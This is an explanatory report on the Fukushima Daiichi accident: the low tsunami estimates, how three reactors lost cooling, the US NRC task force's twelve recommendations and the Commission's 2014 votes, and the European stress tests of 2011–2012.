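At that time, engineers elsewhere commonly corrected for short records by increasing the magnitude of the strongest known earthquake in the region and assuming that it would happen at the closest possible point to the plant. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi's first two reactors did not add this margin. They also ruled out a very large earthquake in the Japan Trench, the boundary between tectonic plates off north-eastern Japan, although earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck similar boundaries in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. The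 design therefore allowed for a tsunami that had crossed the Pacific from Chile, but not for one caused by an earthquake of similar size near the plant.

The builders relied on the low estimate when they laid out the site. They dug down from the natural ground, about 35 metres above the sea, and put the main buildings at 10 metres and the seawater pumps, which carried the reactors' heat to the ocean, at about 4 metres. To protect the emergency diesel generators and batteries against earthquakes, they put most of them low inside the main buildings, in rooms whose ventilation ducts were not watertight.

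In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights, and TEPCO applied it voluntarily. The estimate was 5.7 metres, higher than the ground on which the seawater pumps stood. According to Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, the regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither reviewed the calculation nor changed the licence. They also doubted that the plant could have withstood even a 5.7-metre tsunami, because TEPCO's model left out the detailed layout of the site, which affects how far a wave climbs a slope. The method covered only the height of the water, not its force or the debris it would carry.

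After the 2009 estimate, TEPCO raised the motors of the pumps that removed the reactors' residual heat, but it did nothing to keep water away from the diesel generators.

Japanese rules did not require the plant to have more protection against tsunamis. The general guidelines for reactor design, last updated in 1990, did not mention them. A 2006 revision of the earthquake guidelines added that a plant must keep its safety functions in any tsunami that could "appropriately" be postulated, even a rare one, but gave no method or criteria for choosing those tsunamis. No rule required operators to reassess natural hazards during a plant's life. In February 2011 NISA allowed Unit 1, then almost 40 years old, to run for ten more years. Its review had concentrated on ageing equipment and had not reassessed the tsunami hazard.

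Earthquakes received more attention. On 16 July 2007 the shaking at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, exceeded its design basis, and all the running reactors shut down safely. This and the 2006 guidelines led to a re-evaluation of the earthquake design basis at every Japanese nuclear plant, which raised it at Fukushima Daiichi and other plants. Plants that already met the new level needed no work, so they now had less margin above their design basis. The operator of the Hamaoka plant had strengthened it anyway to restore the margin.

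The 2011 earthquake exceeded the design level at three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking had caused notable damage to safety equipment, which fits the general pattern that damage grows gradually as shaking exceeds the design level.

### The trial calculation

The 2002 method used a standard set of earthquake sources drawn from historical records. Those records contained no tsunami-generating earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, so the method assumed that none would occur there. That same year, the government-funded Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion considered what that part of the trench could produce, rather than relying only on the historical record.

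Between 2007 and 2009 TEPCO tested this approach by simulating a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast. The simulated tsunami reached about 15 metres and flooded the main buildings. TEPCO did not treat this as a new estimate of the hazard, and later described the calculation as part of an internal investigation into how to handle the Headquarters' opinion.

Geological evidence also pointed to larger tsunamis. In the decade or so before the accident, Japanese researchers found layers of sediment, apparently left by tsunamis, in and around Miyagi, the region north of Fukushima. They concluded that massive tsunamis had flooded the area about once every 1,000 years, most recently in 869, and attributed that one to a magnitude 8.3 earthquake. Acton and Hibbs also cite a catalogue of 12 tsunamis of more than 10 metres in and around Japan since 1498. That is about one every 43 years somewhere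 on the coast, though the chance at any single site is much lower.

TEPCO doubted that the trial calculation was reliable and, with other utilities, asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the choice of earthquake sources. The review was still in progress in March 2011. TEPCO had some grounds for doubt, because its engineers had checked their official estimate against tsunami studies by Fukushima Prefecture in 2007 and by neighbouring Ibaraki Prefecture, and neither study gave a higher level at the plant. According to Acton and Hibbs, TEPCO reported the trial results to NISA only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

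Waiting for the review was reasonable, but TEPCO took no protective measures in the meantime, and NISA did not require any. The delay probably seemed harmless. If a wave of that size comes once in 1,000 years, the chance of one striking during a three-year review is about 0.3%. EDF could have made a similar calculation when it postponed raising the dyke at Blayais. But the same reasoning applies to the next three years, so it would always justify waiting.

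### How three reactors lost their cooling

The earthquake struck at 14:46, when Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and the other three were shut down for maintenance. It destroyed all six power lines to the site, and the diesel generators started. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls stopped it. The largest wave followed about ten minutes after that. It was about 6 metres high some 10 kilometres offshore, but earlier waves reflecting off the land reinforced it. It was about 13 metres high when it reached the plant, and the slope then carried it higher.

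The water destroyed the seawater pumps. This stopped the water-cooled diesel generators and also removed the ultimate heat sink, so the reactors could not have discharged their heat to the sea even with electricity. Three of the plant's 13 diesel generators were air-cooled, so they did not need the pumps. All three seem to have escaped the water, but those at Units 2 and 4 sent their power through basement switchgear that flooded. Only the one at Unit 6, which stood higher up in a separate building, kept supplying power.

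The reactors also had cooling systems that could run for a time without alternating current. These needed direct current from batteries to open valves and run instruments, and the batteries were designed to last eight hours. At Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood disabled the direct-current supply within 10 to 15 minutes.

| Reactor | Last cooling system in use | Cooling lost (hours after the earthquake) | Fuel damage began (hours after the earthquake) |
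|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Isolation condenser | about 1 | 3–4 |
| Unit 2 | Steam-driven pump | about 71 | 77 |
| Unit 3 | Two steam-driven pumps, one after the other | about 36 | 42–44 |

The times for Units 2 and 3 in the third column come from Miller and colleagues, and the estimates of fuel damage come from NISA and TEPCO. Unit 1 failed first, partly by bad luck. Its isolation condenser cooled the reactor without pumps, and the operators had been switching it on and off, as their procedures required, to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. It was off when the tsunami hit. The loss of battery power then caused valves inside the containment to close automatically, as designed, and the operators could not restart the condenser.

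The plant had fire engines and a diesel-driven fire pump that could inject water into a reactor regardless of what had caused the loss of cooling. The water could not enter until the reactor pressure fell below 8 bar, and on the evening of 11 March the pressure in Unit 1 was still about 70 bar. Operators could lower the pressure by opening relief valves, but these also needed battery power.

This problem decided the outcome at Unit 3. Early on 13 March, its operators feared that the steam-driven pump would soon break and release radioactive steam outside the containment. They turned it off, intending to open the relief valves and switch to the fire pump. The valves did not open, the pressure rose beyond what the fire pump could overcome, and the operators could not restart the steam-driven pump. Workers eventually powered the valves with car batteries. Even with a portable pump, somebody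 must be able to reduce the reactor's pressure before the fuel overheats.

### Several reactors, few instruments and little outside help

Many of the plant's emergency arrangements assumed that a neighbouring reactor would be working. Power cables connected the reactors in pairs, so that Unit 1 could draw power from Unit 2, Unit 3 from Unit 4 and Unit 5 from Unit 6. The tsunami disabled both reactors in the first two pairs. The surviving generator at Unit 6 saved Unit 5, which was already shut down and producing much less heat, but no cable connected that generator to Units 1 to 4, where power was needed most.

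Accidents at neighbouring reactors also undid the work of the emergency teams. By 15:30 on 12 March, workers had laid a seawater hose to Unit 1 and restored some electricity. At 15:36 hydrogen exploded in the Unit 1 building and damaged the hose and the cables before anyone could use them. The next day the site superintendent had workers prepare a path for releasing pressure from the Unit 2 containment while radiation there was still low enough. On 14 March an explosion at Unit 3 closed a valve on that path, and nobody could reopen it. The teams were also drawing seawater for Units 1 and 3 from a single pit. When it ran low, they kept the remaining water for Unit 3, which delayed the supply to Unit 1.

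Without instrument readings, it was hard to decide which reactor to help first. Operators in the shared control room for Units 1 and 2 could not read the water level or pressure in either reactor. On the evening of 11 March they assumed the worst about Unit 2 and predicted that its fuel would be exposed at about 21:40. After that prediction, the government ordered its first evacuation, out to 3 kilometres. But Unit 2's cooling system was still running, as a team confirmed only in the early hours of 12 March, while the fuel in Unit 1 was already overheating. More pumps would not have solved this problem, because the staff also needed to know which reactor to connect them to.

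Within an hour of the blackout, TEPCO began sending vehicles carrying mobile power equipment. The earthquake and tsunami had wrecked infrastructure across the region, and the first vehicle arrived at about 22:00, after the fuel in Unit 1 had been failing for several hours. By 10:15 the next morning 23 vehicles had reached the plant, but most of the switchboards they would normally have connected to had flooded. Workers moved in the dark among debris and open manholes, and later in high radiation.

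A Japanese government commission criticised the operators of Units 1 and 3 for delays in starting emergency cooling. Acton and Hibbs thought this unfair, at least for Unit 1, since the operators had little reason to suspect that its cooling had failed until fuel damage was imminent. They argued that emergency measures can succeed only if staff have prepared and practised them and can carry them out with what is already on the site. TEPCO's accident guidelines did not cover a loss of power at several reactors at once, and its staff had never trained for one.

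Some of the most useful equipment at the plant had been added to protect against a different hazard. Fire engines injected water into Unit 1 through a port that TEPCO had installed in 2010 as a fire precaution, after the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The port let water reach the reactor without the plant's own pumps, although the water came too late to save the fuel.

### Plants that came through the same tsunami

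The Tokai 2 plant, about 160 kilometres south of Fukushima, had begun to improve its protection before 2011. Its operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had built a wall to protect two seawater pump pits and was sealing the gaps around the pipes that entered them. The pumps for two diesel generators stayed dry in the pit where the sealing was finished, but water destroyed the pump for a third generator in the other pit. Acton and Hibbs judged that without this work Tokai 2 would almost certainly have lost all three generators.

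This is good evidence that a modest improvement against a specific hazard can prevent a blackout, even when half finished. It is weaker evidence about what would have saved Fukushima Daiichi, because the height of the tsunami varied greatly along the coast. At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres away, the tsunami was 9 metres high and the plant stood on ground at an elevation of 12 metres.

The Chinshan plant in Taiwan had reactors of essentially the same design as Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi. Its designers allowed for a tsunami of 10.73 metres and placed the plant at 12 metres, with two gas-turbine generators at 22 metres and two water reservoirs at 62 metres. A wave like the one at Fukushima would still have flooded the main buildings, but it would not have reached the generators or reservoirs. These might not have been enough if the switchgear below had flooded, as it did at Fukushima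 Daiichi Units 2 and 4.

### What Japan knew about Blayais

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body to which Japan belongs, studied the Blayais flood between 1999 and 2001. Japanese industry officials told Acton and Hibbs that Japanese experts knew about the flood but did not rigorously re-examine the flood protection of Japanese plants. Later floods at nuclear plants were also warnings. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India, and an earthquake in 2007 broke an underground firefighting pipe at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, flooding a reactor building.

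Adopting the full French revision would have only partly helped Japan. The French engineers still assumed that allowing for storm surge also covered tsunamis, so their method for setting flood levels would not have improved Japan's tsunami estimates. Their work on watertight buildings was more useful, because the rooms at Fukushima Daiichi that held the generators, batteries and switchgear were much like the basements that flooded at Blayais.

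Sealing the buildings would have been difficult. The water reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level and the buildings stood at 10 metres, so the doors would have been under 4 to 5 metres of water. Near the ground, water that deep presses on each square metre with the weight of 4 to 5 tonnes, and the moving wave and its debris would have added to the load. The official estimate of 6.1 metres was below the level of the buildings, so seals designed only for that estimate would not have needed to resist any water and might have achieved nothing.

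There are several explanations for why Blayais changed so little. The IAEA emphasised a widespread assumption in Japan that the plants were already safe, which discouraged people from questioning their safety. Acton and Hibbs pointed to the regulator, NISA, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Senior regulators had gone on to jobs at the utilities, and NISA's technical advisers included people on loan from the industry. Acton and Hibbs also thought that Japanese engineers focused on earthquakes to the exclusion of other hazards, and reported that people in Japan disagreed about which cause mattered most.

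These explanations are compatible, but the absence of a duty to reassess hazards seems the most direct. The French operator, EDF, was also confident and put off work. The difference was that the French regulator ordered a review of all 19 sites, which cost EDF 110 million euros. Each country responded most thoroughly to what had happened at home. France ordered its review after a flood at a French plant, and Japan made changes after the earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Belgium included Blayais in a review of its plants in 2006 and 2007, but had not carried out all the resulting recommendations by 2011.

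### Was the accident foreseeable?

A commission set up by the Japanese parliament gave the harshest assessment in July 2012. It concluded that the direct causes of the accident were foreseeable and that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", as DW reported in *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012). Acton and Hibbs had called the accident preventable four months earlier, and the tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu reached the same conclusion in 2015, as reported in *Study says Fukushima disaster was preventable* (2015). An IAEA fact-finding mission in 2011 had concluded more narrowly that the plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis.

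The IAEA's 2015 report supports both sides. It confirms that Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, but it also notes that earthquakes of that size had occurred in similar settings elsewhere and that TEPCO's trial calculation had come close to the actual flood level.

The main objection to calling the accident foreseeable is that hindsight picks out the warning that came true. Before 2011 TEPCO's official estimates all put the tsunami at about 6 metres or less, and the higher figures came from trial calculations that went beyond the accepted method. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, whose earthquake model gave the 15-metre result, was not reliably right either. In January 2011 it repeated its forecast of a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years. The actual earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released more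 than 100 times as much energy. The 15-metre calculation was also partly right by coincidence, since it assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, which releases about a tenth of the energy of the real one. Nobody has counted how many equally alarming calculations, at other plants and for other hazards, have not come true. Acton and Hibbs accepted part of this objection, writing only that better practice "might" have predicted the disaster.

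However, the company should have taken the trial calculation seriously even if it doubted the result. Suppose an engineer in 2009 gave the calculation a 10% chance of being right and, if it was right, expected such a wave about once in 1,000 years. The chance of the wave in any given year would then be about 1 in 10,000, which is the rarity that international guidance asked plants to consider for earthquakes and tsunamis. The 1,000-year figure comes from sediments further north and may not apply to the site, but the engineer would have had to be much more sceptical to treat the wave as negligible.

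The objection also concerns only the size of the wave, and the strongest part of the case that the accident was preventable does not depend on that size. Blayais had already shown that water in low rooms could disable duplicated equipment, so it was possible to see that a single flood could disable every generator in a row of basements without predicting a 15-metre tsunami. Protecting against that failure did not require a correct earthquake model, and some measures, such as an air-cooled generator with its switchgear on high ground, would have been cheap compared with a 15-metre seawall.

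It is less clear that following other countries' practice would have been enough, as Acton and Hibbs argued it would. German plants had additional generators in protected buildings, and several Swiss plants could draw cooling water from wells. But some European experts told Acton and Hibbs that Fukushima Daiichi probably met the American rule for station blackouts. American plants also had portable equipment introduced after the attacks of 2001. One American expert thought it might have saved the reactors in Japan, although nothing in the guidance would have protected it from a flood. German rules did not require an alternative heat sink, and none of the reactors then operating in France had one.

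## The US task force of 2011 and its twelve recommendations

On 23 March 2011, twelve days after the tsunami, Gregory Jaczko, chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the agency's staff to examine whether American rules needed to change. The NRC's five commissioners decide policy by vote, and a much larger staff writes and enforces the rules. Six senior staff members, led by Charles Miller, formed the Near-Term Task Force. They had about 90 days and delivered their report on 12 July. They worked separately from the industry's reviews, drew on the team that the NRC had sent to Japan, and visited two American plants with inspectors to see how the operators had prepared for severe accidents.

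Miller and colleagues concluded that an accident like Fukushima's was unlikely in the United States and that the plants could keep running. They still made twelve recommendations because they thought protection against events outside the design basis was uneven.

### A patchwork of rules

The NRC and its predecessor licensed most operating American plants against a list of events settled in the 1960s and 1970s. When the NRC learned of a danger outside the list, it usually wrote a separate requirement instead of changing the list. The task force called the result a "patchwork".

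The station blackout rule of the 1980s is one example. The NRC classed it as a safety enhancement, so it had to pass the cost test for backfitting. Blackout equipment did not have to meet the quality assurance standards for ordinary safety equipment. The rule required operators to keep the core cool and the containment intact, but not to cool the spent fuel pools or prevent leaks from the main coolant pump seals.

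The measures against large fires and explosions had a different legal basis. The NRC ordered them in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001, and later made them a regulation. It treated them as part of adequate protection, so no cost test applied, but it set no specific quality requirements for the equipment. American plants therefore had two sets of arrangements for cooling a reactor without normal power, neither of which took account of floods.

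The NRC relied on voluntary measures for accidents in which the core had already begun to melt. One was the hardened vent, a strong pipe that releases pressure from the containment. The first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had a small type of containment called Mark I, which is more likely than larger types to fail once the core is damaged. In 1989 the NRC asked American plants with Mark I containments about installing hardened vents, and all of them eventually did. But at some plants the vent valves ran on alternating current, so a blackout could have stopped operators from opening them from the control room. NRC inspectors paid little attention to voluntary measures because they had no requirement to inspect against.

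Reviewers had asked for something more systematic before. In 1980, a study of the previous year's accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted, recommended that the NRC expand its list of design-basis accidents and rely far more on probabilistic risk assessment. The Commission responded mainly by encouraging plant operators to look for weak points in their plants, and in 1991 it extended the search to earthquakes, fires, high winds and floods. The NRC did not verify the results, and operators did not have to report whether they had made the improvements they proposed.

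### The twelve recommendations by layer of defence

| Layer | What the task force recommended |
|---|---|
| All layers | 1. Set up a coherent framework of rules that balances defence in depth with risk assessment |
| Preventing damage | 2. Re-evaluate earthquake and flood protection at every plant and upgrade it where necessary |
| | 3. Study fires and floods that earthquakes cause inside a plant* |
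| Limiting damage | 4. Strengthen the ability to cope with a station blackout |
| | 5. Require reliable hardened vents in Mark I and the similar Mark II containments |
| | 6. Study the control of hydrogen* |
| | 7. Improve the water supply and instruments of used-fuel pools |
| | 8. Combine the separate sets of emergency procedures |
| Protecting the public | 9. Plan for long blackouts and for accidents at several reactors at once |
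| | 10. Study further emergency planning for such accidents* |
| | 11. Study decision-making, radiation monitoring and public education* |
| NRC oversight | 12. Give defence in depth more weight in inspections |

The asterisks mark topics that the task force left for a longer review.

**Recommendation 2** came from large differences between plants. At some sites, engineers had calculated the largest credible flood differently for neighboring reactors because the NRC had licensed them at different times. Some operators planned to hold back water with sandbags and temporary walls. Some plants' designers had considered dam failures caused by earthquakes but not by other means. Plants on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts had no tsunami analysis in their licensing documents. The NRC had meant to issue guidance on tsunami flooding in 1977 but never finished it.

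Miller and colleagues wanted the NRC to order every operator to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards with current methods, upgrade the plant if necessary, and repeat the calculation every ten years. Until the first recalculation was finished, staff would walk through each plant and check barriers and seals. The flood review would cover rain, rivers, storm surges, seiches, tsunamis, dam failures and leaks inside the plant, close to the range French engineers had covered after Blayais. By early 2014 American operators were re-evaluating both hazards.

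**Recommendation 4** was the most detailed. It divided a blackout into three stages and required the operator to be able to manage each one at every reactor on the site at once.

1. For at least 8 hours, permanently installed equipment that does not need alternating current would cool the core and the used fuel. Operators would have to do only routine tasks, which would leave them free to restore power or set up other equipment.
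2. For at least 72 hours, the plant would manage with its own resources, including portable equipment that staff had set up during the first 8 hours.
3. After that, equipment from elsewhere would take over. Operators would have to arrange it in advance and show that it could arrive within the 72 hours even if a disaster had damaged the roads. Several plants could share it if one disaster was unlikely to strike them all.

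The second stage would have covered Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi, which lost their cooling within 72 hours. The third stage would also have been needed, because Units 1 to 4 had no alternating current for many days.

The equipment would be useless if the same flood reached it. Miller and colleagues pointed to Units 5 and 6, where about a metre of water had destroyed much of the important equipment. They proposed putting the 8-hour equipment one floor (about 5 to 6 metres) above the design-basis flood level, or in watertight enclosures. They chose this margin as a practical rule because a full probabilistic study of floods at each site would have delayed the work.

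The margin of 5 to 6 metres would not have been enough at Fukushima Daiichi. Added to TEPCO's estimate of 6.1 metres, it gives about 11 to 12 metres, and the water reached 14 to 15. Only the watertight enclosures could have saved the equipment. A fixed margin protects a plant only if the design-basis level is roughly right, so Recommendation 4 depended on operators carrying out Recommendation 2 properly.

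### How far the review looked beyond Fukushima

The task force considered only matters with a "nexus" to the Fukushima accident, meaning a link to its cause, to how equipment and staff responded, or to how it developed. It justified this limit by citing the aftermath of Three Mile Island, when the NRC imposed about 120 actions per plant. Some were general improvements unrelated to any weakness that accident had revealed, and the NRC later removed measures that had brought little safety benefit.

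This warning is reasonable, but it does not quite justify the limit. The task force itself said the measures had failed because nobody had put them through a structured review, and a wider search for hazards could have included one. The shortage of time seems a better justification, since six people could hardly have examined every hazard at about 100 reactors in 90 days.

The limit affected the task force's recommendations. It considered earthquakes, floods, high winds and fires outside the plant, but asked for new hazard studies only for earthquakes and floods, because knowledge of these two had advanced most since the plants were built and the existing rules for wind and fire seemed to leave enough margin. It also thought that neither wind nor fire had a cliff edge, a point beyond which a slightly more severe event causes much worse consequences. It did not directly address security, although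 the equipment that plants had acquired after 2001 was central to its proposals.

Recommendation 4 was more general than the hazard reviews because it started from the loss of a safety function. But it covered only losses of power and cooling, so it would do little, for example, if the control rods failed to enter the core during a disturbance. Regulators had worried about that accident since the early 1970s and eventually wrote a separate rule for it.

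### Recommendation 1: a framework for the unexpected

Recommendation 1 went well beyond the accident, and Miller and colleagues called the NRC's approach "incomplete without a strong program for dealing with the unexpected". They proposed leaving the design basis largely unchanged and gathering the rules for more severe events, to be called "extended design-basis" requirements, into a separate part of the regulations. This part would have its own quality standards and procedure for approving changes to a plant.

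Probabilistic risk assessment would help decide what belonged in the design basis and what belonged in the extended category. Events above a certain frequency would stay in the design basis, under the strictest standards. Rarer events with serious consequences would go into the extended category. The NRC could add matters that it had left to voluntary action and move some design-basis requirements down to the extended category. The framework would guide decisions about which requirements to have, but would not by itself add or remove any.

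Such a framework would probably have been better at catching neglected dangers than unimagined ones. A risk assessment ranks only the chains of failures that somebody has put into the model, so it could have drawn attention to an upstream dam that the licensing documents omitted. Protection against an event that nobody had modelled would have to come from the other half of the proposal, defence in depth, which requires a working layer of protection even where nobody can say what would make it necessary.

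### What the staff proposed instead

The Commission acted quickly on most of the report. The staff sorted the recommendations into three tiers, the first for those the NRC could start without unnecessary delay and had the people to carry out, according to its *Staff Assessment and Prioritization of Near-Term Task Force (NTTF) Recommendations*. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the Commission told the staff to start on seven recommendations immediately and to finish a new station blackout rule by April 2014. In March 2013 the Commission merged that rule with the one for used-fuel pools, according to the NRC's *Consolidation of Japan Lessons Learned Near-Term Task Force Recommendations 4 and 7* (2013).

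In December 2011 four of the five commissioners thought it too early to decide whether the new measures were legally a matter of adequate protection, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Markey, a critic of the agency in Congress. The Commission used adequate protection as the legal basis in 2012, when it ordered plants to obtain portable equipment for long blackouts.

The Commission had separated Recommendation 1 from the others in August 2011 and had given the staff 18 months to return with options. The staff answered in December 2013 with a paper known as SECY-13-0132, the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1* (2013). It contained three smaller proposals:

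- a category called "design-basis extension", which the staff would set up through internal guidance and apply only to future requirements
- a policy statement defining defence in depth
- clearer rules on when the NRC may rely on voluntary industry measures, with a check on the most important existing ones

The staff thought the full version of Recommendation 1 would not substantively improve safety and could take resources from more useful work, especially since the new portable equipment was already reducing risk. They expected only modest benefits even from their own proposals, and described keeping the existing framework as a "viable and acceptable alternative". In a February 2014 letter to the risk analyst Robert Budnitz, the NRC (2014) acknowledged that the proposals stopped short of the long-term programme he had urged.

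### Conditions or events

On 10 January 2014, Anthony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, told the commissioners he agreed that the NRC had dealt with beyond-design-basis issues inconsistently (NRC, 2014). But he opposed extending design-basis methods to them. The design basis consists of defined events, such as the complete break of the largest pipe, whereas the new equipment was for a condition, such as the loss of all alternating current, whatever the cause. He argued that if the NRC instead chose a more severe flood or earthquake to design for, somebody could always postulate a worse one.

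This is a good argument for cause-independent protection, and it explains why the industry preferred portable equipment to a longer list of hazards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agreed that the equipment should be flexible but said operators still had to show that it would work in selected circumstances and survive the event that made it necessary. The equipment from the 2002 measures had no flood protection, which supports his point. Somebody has to choose a flood level even for equipment that is meant to work after any event.

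Lyman also objected that the staff would apply the new category only to future issues. Without a review of existing plants, he said, the NRC would be "merely fighting the last war". The staff answered that earlier programmes had looked for weak points at individual plants and that current inspections continued to do so. But according to an industry research report that Lyman cited, the voluntary searches of the 1990s had found no flood vulnerabilities at any American plant. In 2011 the task force had found plants that relied on sandbags, which suggests those searches had not been thorough.

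Industry representatives disagreed about the scope of a new framework. Roy Linthicum, who spoke for risk specialists at plants with pressurised-water reactors, wanted it to cover existing rules as well as future ones. He hoped it would use each plant's own risk assessment and relieve operators of rules that brought little benefit. Pietrangelo sympathised but thought the idea impractical. The industry had spent almost a decade trying to revise the rule for the largest pipe break on the basis of risk, and the Commission had sent the result back to the staff.

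### The Commission's decision

The five commissioners voted between January and April 2014, and the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) gives their reasons. Several wanted to move the first two proposals into a longer-term project, the Risk Management Regulatory Framework, which was to cover everything the NRC regulates.

| Commissioner | New category of events | Policy on defence in depth | Voluntary measures |
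|---|---|---|---|
| Macfarlane (chairman) | Move to the wider project | Move to the wider project | Approve |
| Apostolakis | Reconsider after a decision on the wider project | Move to the wider project | Approve |
| Magwood | Reject | Wait for the wider project | Only check existing measures |
| Ostendorff | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Svinicki | Reject | Reject | Reject |

George Apostolakis, a specialist in risk assessment, wrote that the proposals did not "come close to what the NTTF [the task force] envisioned". He wanted a systematic search for dangers outside the design basis, plant by plant, because generic rules would miss differences such as those between Indian Point 2 and 3, two reactors of similar design on one site whose levels and sources of risk differed. He also doubted the staff's finding that such a search would cost too much, because they had made no rigorous calculation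 and seemed to have counted work that operators were already doing for other reasons.

Kristine Svinicki thought that even the reduced proposals would cost far more than the staff expected. She also objected to creating a new category of regulation through internal guidance, without the public process that a formal rule requires. William Magwood saw no need for the category, since the portable equipment was meant for a broad range of events. He thought Recommendation 1 had always been more a suggestion for improving the framework than a response to Fukushima. William Ostendorff had disputed the word "patchwork" throughout, because he thought that rules added after experience strengthened the system. He still supported the category, partly because a senior manager had told him that having it would have made it easier to decide how operators should store the new equipment.

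Svinicki and Ostendorff both relied heavily on the record since 2011, arguing that the existing framework worked because the NRC had ordered major improvements within three years. This is good evidence that the framework can respond to an accident that has already happened, but the record was weaker on the task force's concern, which was dangers that had not yet caused one. The NRC had opened a review of new earthquake estimates in 2005 and proposed one on upstream dam failures in August 2010, and both were still in progress when the task force reported. The agency had noticed both dangers without an accident to prompt it, but had not yet required plants to act on either.

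The Commission's decision to postpone Recommendation 1 let the staff concentrate on equipment and hazard reviews, which improved safety sooner. The delay also let the commissioners cite those improvements as a reason not to change the framework when they returned to it.

The Commission issued its decision on 19 May 2014. Only Ostendorff had supported the new category as the staff proposed it. He, Magwood and Svinicki all wanted to close Recommendation 1. Four of the five had supported at least a check on existing voluntary measures. The others who saw merit in a broader framework had left it to the wider project, which Apostolakis expected to take 10 to 15 years.

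A separate proposal would have required operating plants to keep their risk assessments up to date and submit them to the NRC, as applicants for new reactors already had to do. Apostolakis's vote did not count because his term ended on 30 June 2014, before voting was complete. The remaining commissioners did not approve the proposal, according to an NRC memorandum. Every operating plant had such an assessment in 2011, but they varied in scope, and most did not have to meet any quality standard set or endorsed by the NRC.

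## The European stress tests of 2011 and 2012

On 24 and 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the heads of the EU's governments called for a safety review of every nuclear power plant in the Union. On 24 May, the European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which represents the national regulators, agreed on a specification based on a draft by the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA). The reviews, which became known as the stress tests, covered 145 reactors in 15 EU countries, 132 of them still operating in October 2012, as well as five in Switzerland and 15 in Ukraine.

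The American task force had reviewed the rules. The European regulators instead asked every operator to calculate how its own plant would fail.

### Starting from the failure

An ordinary safety case starts with a list of events and shows that the plant survives them. In a stress test, the operator assumed that an event had already overwhelmed the plant's defences and worked out how long the fuel would last. According to ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012), the test had three parts:

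1. Extreme natural events. The operator showed that the plant met its design basis for earthquakes, floods and bad weather. It then raised the hazard in steps, looked for the cliff edge and proposed ways to move it further off.
2. Loss of power and cooling. The operator assumed that the plant had lost the grid, then its emergency alternating-current supply as well, then its ultimate heat sink, and finally the heat sink and all alternating current together. For each case it calculated the coping time, which is how long staff have before the fuel overheats.
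3. Severe accident management. The operator assumed that the fuel was already failing and checked whether its staff could still prevent a large release, for example by stopping hydrogen explosions and relieving the pressure in the containment.

Operators had to assume these failures however unlikely they were. An operator that followed the specification could not set aside a scenario because it doubted the underlying model, as TEPCO had done with its 15-metre tsunami calculation. For example, if fuel would overheat two hours into a blackout and staff need three hours to connect a mobile generator, the plant has a problem regardless of how often blackouts occur.

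The stress tests did not consider how likely the assumed failures were. Two plants could have the same coping time even if one had two emergency generators and the other had eight, which made a blackout much less likely at the second. ENSREG acknowledged that the method could not easily measure how well a plant's design prevented the failures that the test assumed. The results therefore showed where a plant was vulnerable but gave little help in deciding which weakness to fix first.

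### A blackout at Olkiluoto

Olkiluoto 1 and 2 are boiling-water reactors on the Finnish coast that have run since 1979 and 1982. Their design basis includes loss of the grid, for which they have eight emergency diesel generators. Across Europe, emergency diesel generators typically had enough fuel and oil on site to run for three to eight days.

The next step was to assume that the diesel generators failed too. At Olkiluoto, electric motors drove all the core cooling systems, so the reactors lacked steam-driven pumps like those that cooled Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi for more than a day. The European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) reports that, on cautious assumptions, the fuel would begin to overheat within 30 to 40 minutes. The danger is greatest if the blackout comes just as the reactor shuts down, because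 the fuel then produces the most decay heat.

Half an hour is too short for help to arrive from outside, as the first mobile power vehicle reached Fukushima Daiichi more than six hours after its blackout. The remedies for Olkiluoto therefore relied mostly on permanently installed equipment. The operator considered adding a ninth generator, in a separate flood-protected building, that could supply either reactor. It also considered replacing the other eight with models that could be cooled by air as well as seawater, and planned a way to pump water into the reactors with diesel-driven fire pumps. The reactors already had ways to lower their pressure and keep the relief valves open, the step that failed at Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi. The Finnish regulator also demanded a plan for removing decay heat with no alternating current at all.

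Other reactors had more time. ENSREG's report gives these typical figures for a blackout in which staff take no countermeasures:

| Reactor or pool | Time until the fuel overheats |
|---|---|
| Some boiling-water reactors with only electric pumps | 30–40 minutes |
| Large pressurised-water reactor at full power | 1–4 hours |
| Pressurised-water reactor open for refuelling, a few days after shutdown | 1–3 hours |
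| Small pressurised-water reactor | about 10 hours |
| British advanced gas-cooled reactor | more than 10 hours |
| Used-fuel pool holding a whole core | 7–9 hours until the water no longer covers the fuel |

Countermeasures lengthen these times. In a pressurised-water reactor, diesel-driven pumps that feed the steam generators can keep the fuel safe for more than 72 hours, and independent pumps from the fire-water system can extend this to 8–10 days.

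Batteries were a more common weakness. Most European plants had batteries designed to last one to three hours, although tests at some plants suggested they could last six to nine. The peer reviewers repeatedly asked regulators to consider ways to recharge them from small generators.

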